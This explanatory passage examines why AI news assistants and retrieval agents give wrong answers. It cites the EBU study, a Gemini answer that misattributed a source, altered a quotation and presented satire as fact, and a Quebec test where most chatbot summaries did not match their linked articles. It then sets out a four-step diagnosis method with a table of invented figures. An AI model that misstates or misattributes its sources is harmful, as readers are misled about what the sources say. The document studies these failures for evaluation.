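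Neither category corresponds exactly to faults in the agent or faults in the source. Bad sourcing covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, missing sources and references that nobody can verify. The accuracy category includes altered quotations, which are failures of faithfulness, and, according to EBU (2025), both invented details and outdated information. An outdated detail might come from the model's memory or from an old article that the assistant reported faithfully.

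When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer had three kinds of fault. Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information, which better attribution would fix. It also added words to a quotation from the programme, an error that could be fixed by comparing the quotation with the transcript. Finally, it presented the programme, which was satire, as fact. The programme was genuine, but Gemini shouldn't have used it for a serious question, so the fix is to label such programmes or keep them out of news answers.

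The questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder than usual. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants treat their journalism. The assistants have changed since then, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, that gave similar results.

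In a smaller test, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the main news in Quebec every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the chatbots gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. The chatbot's summary matched the article in only 142 of those 311 cases. Checking only whether each link led to an article would have caught 528 failures and missed 169.

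### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A company can separate the causes more cleanly than the EBU could, because it has its own agent's traces and can ask the people who set its policies. For each wrong answer, an engineer can work through four steps:

1. Inspect the trace. Find out which pages reached the model's input, and in which version.
2. Compare the answer with the page. If the page supports the answer, the agent was faithful.
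3. Compare the page with the truth. For a refund policy, that means asking the person who sets it, since another copy in the document store may contain the same error.
4. Rerun the question with a corrected page, changing nothing else. If the answer is now right, correcting the source is enough. If it is still wrong, the agent needs repair too.

The rerun is necessary because a faulty page can hide the agent's own errors. An agent that copied "30 days" from an outdated page looks faithful, but it might still leave out the rule about sale items once the page is correct. Answers vary between attempts, so the engineer should run each version several times. If the page was already correct, the trace shows whether the search or the reading went wrong.

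Suppose the shop applies this to 100 wrong answers. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the first three steps show | Answers | Correcting the source is enough | Repairing the agent is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the page, page is wrong | 40 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer differs from the page, page is right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Answer differs from the page, page is wrong | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
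| No relevant page in the input, right page in the store | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| No relevant page in the input, no right page in the store | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 44 | 15 |

The rerun turns 36 of the 40 faithful errors into correct answers. In the other four, the agent misreports the corrected page. The third row includes three answers that the agent garbled because the old page contradicted itself, and a clear new page fixes them. In the last row, someone has to write the missing page before the rerun. The agent then finds it in two cases and still answers from memory in four.

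Correcting the sources could therefore fix 41 of the answers, and repairing the agent could fix 44. The other 15 need both fixes. With 100 answers, the margin of error on each figure is up to about 10 points, so the difference between 41 and 44 could be due to chance. The shop can still conclude that either team working alone would leave more than half of the errors.

A verifier would have passed all 40 answers in the first row, while abstaining whenever there was no relevant page would have prevented the 20 answers in the last two rows.

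Whichever team starts second will also look more effective, because the 15 answers that need both repairs are only fixed once the second is done. If the shop corrects its pages first, that fixes 41 answers, and repairing the agent then fixes 59. If it repairs the agent first, that fixes 44, and correcting the pages then fixes 56. A vendor can therefore make either product look better by choosing when to measure it.
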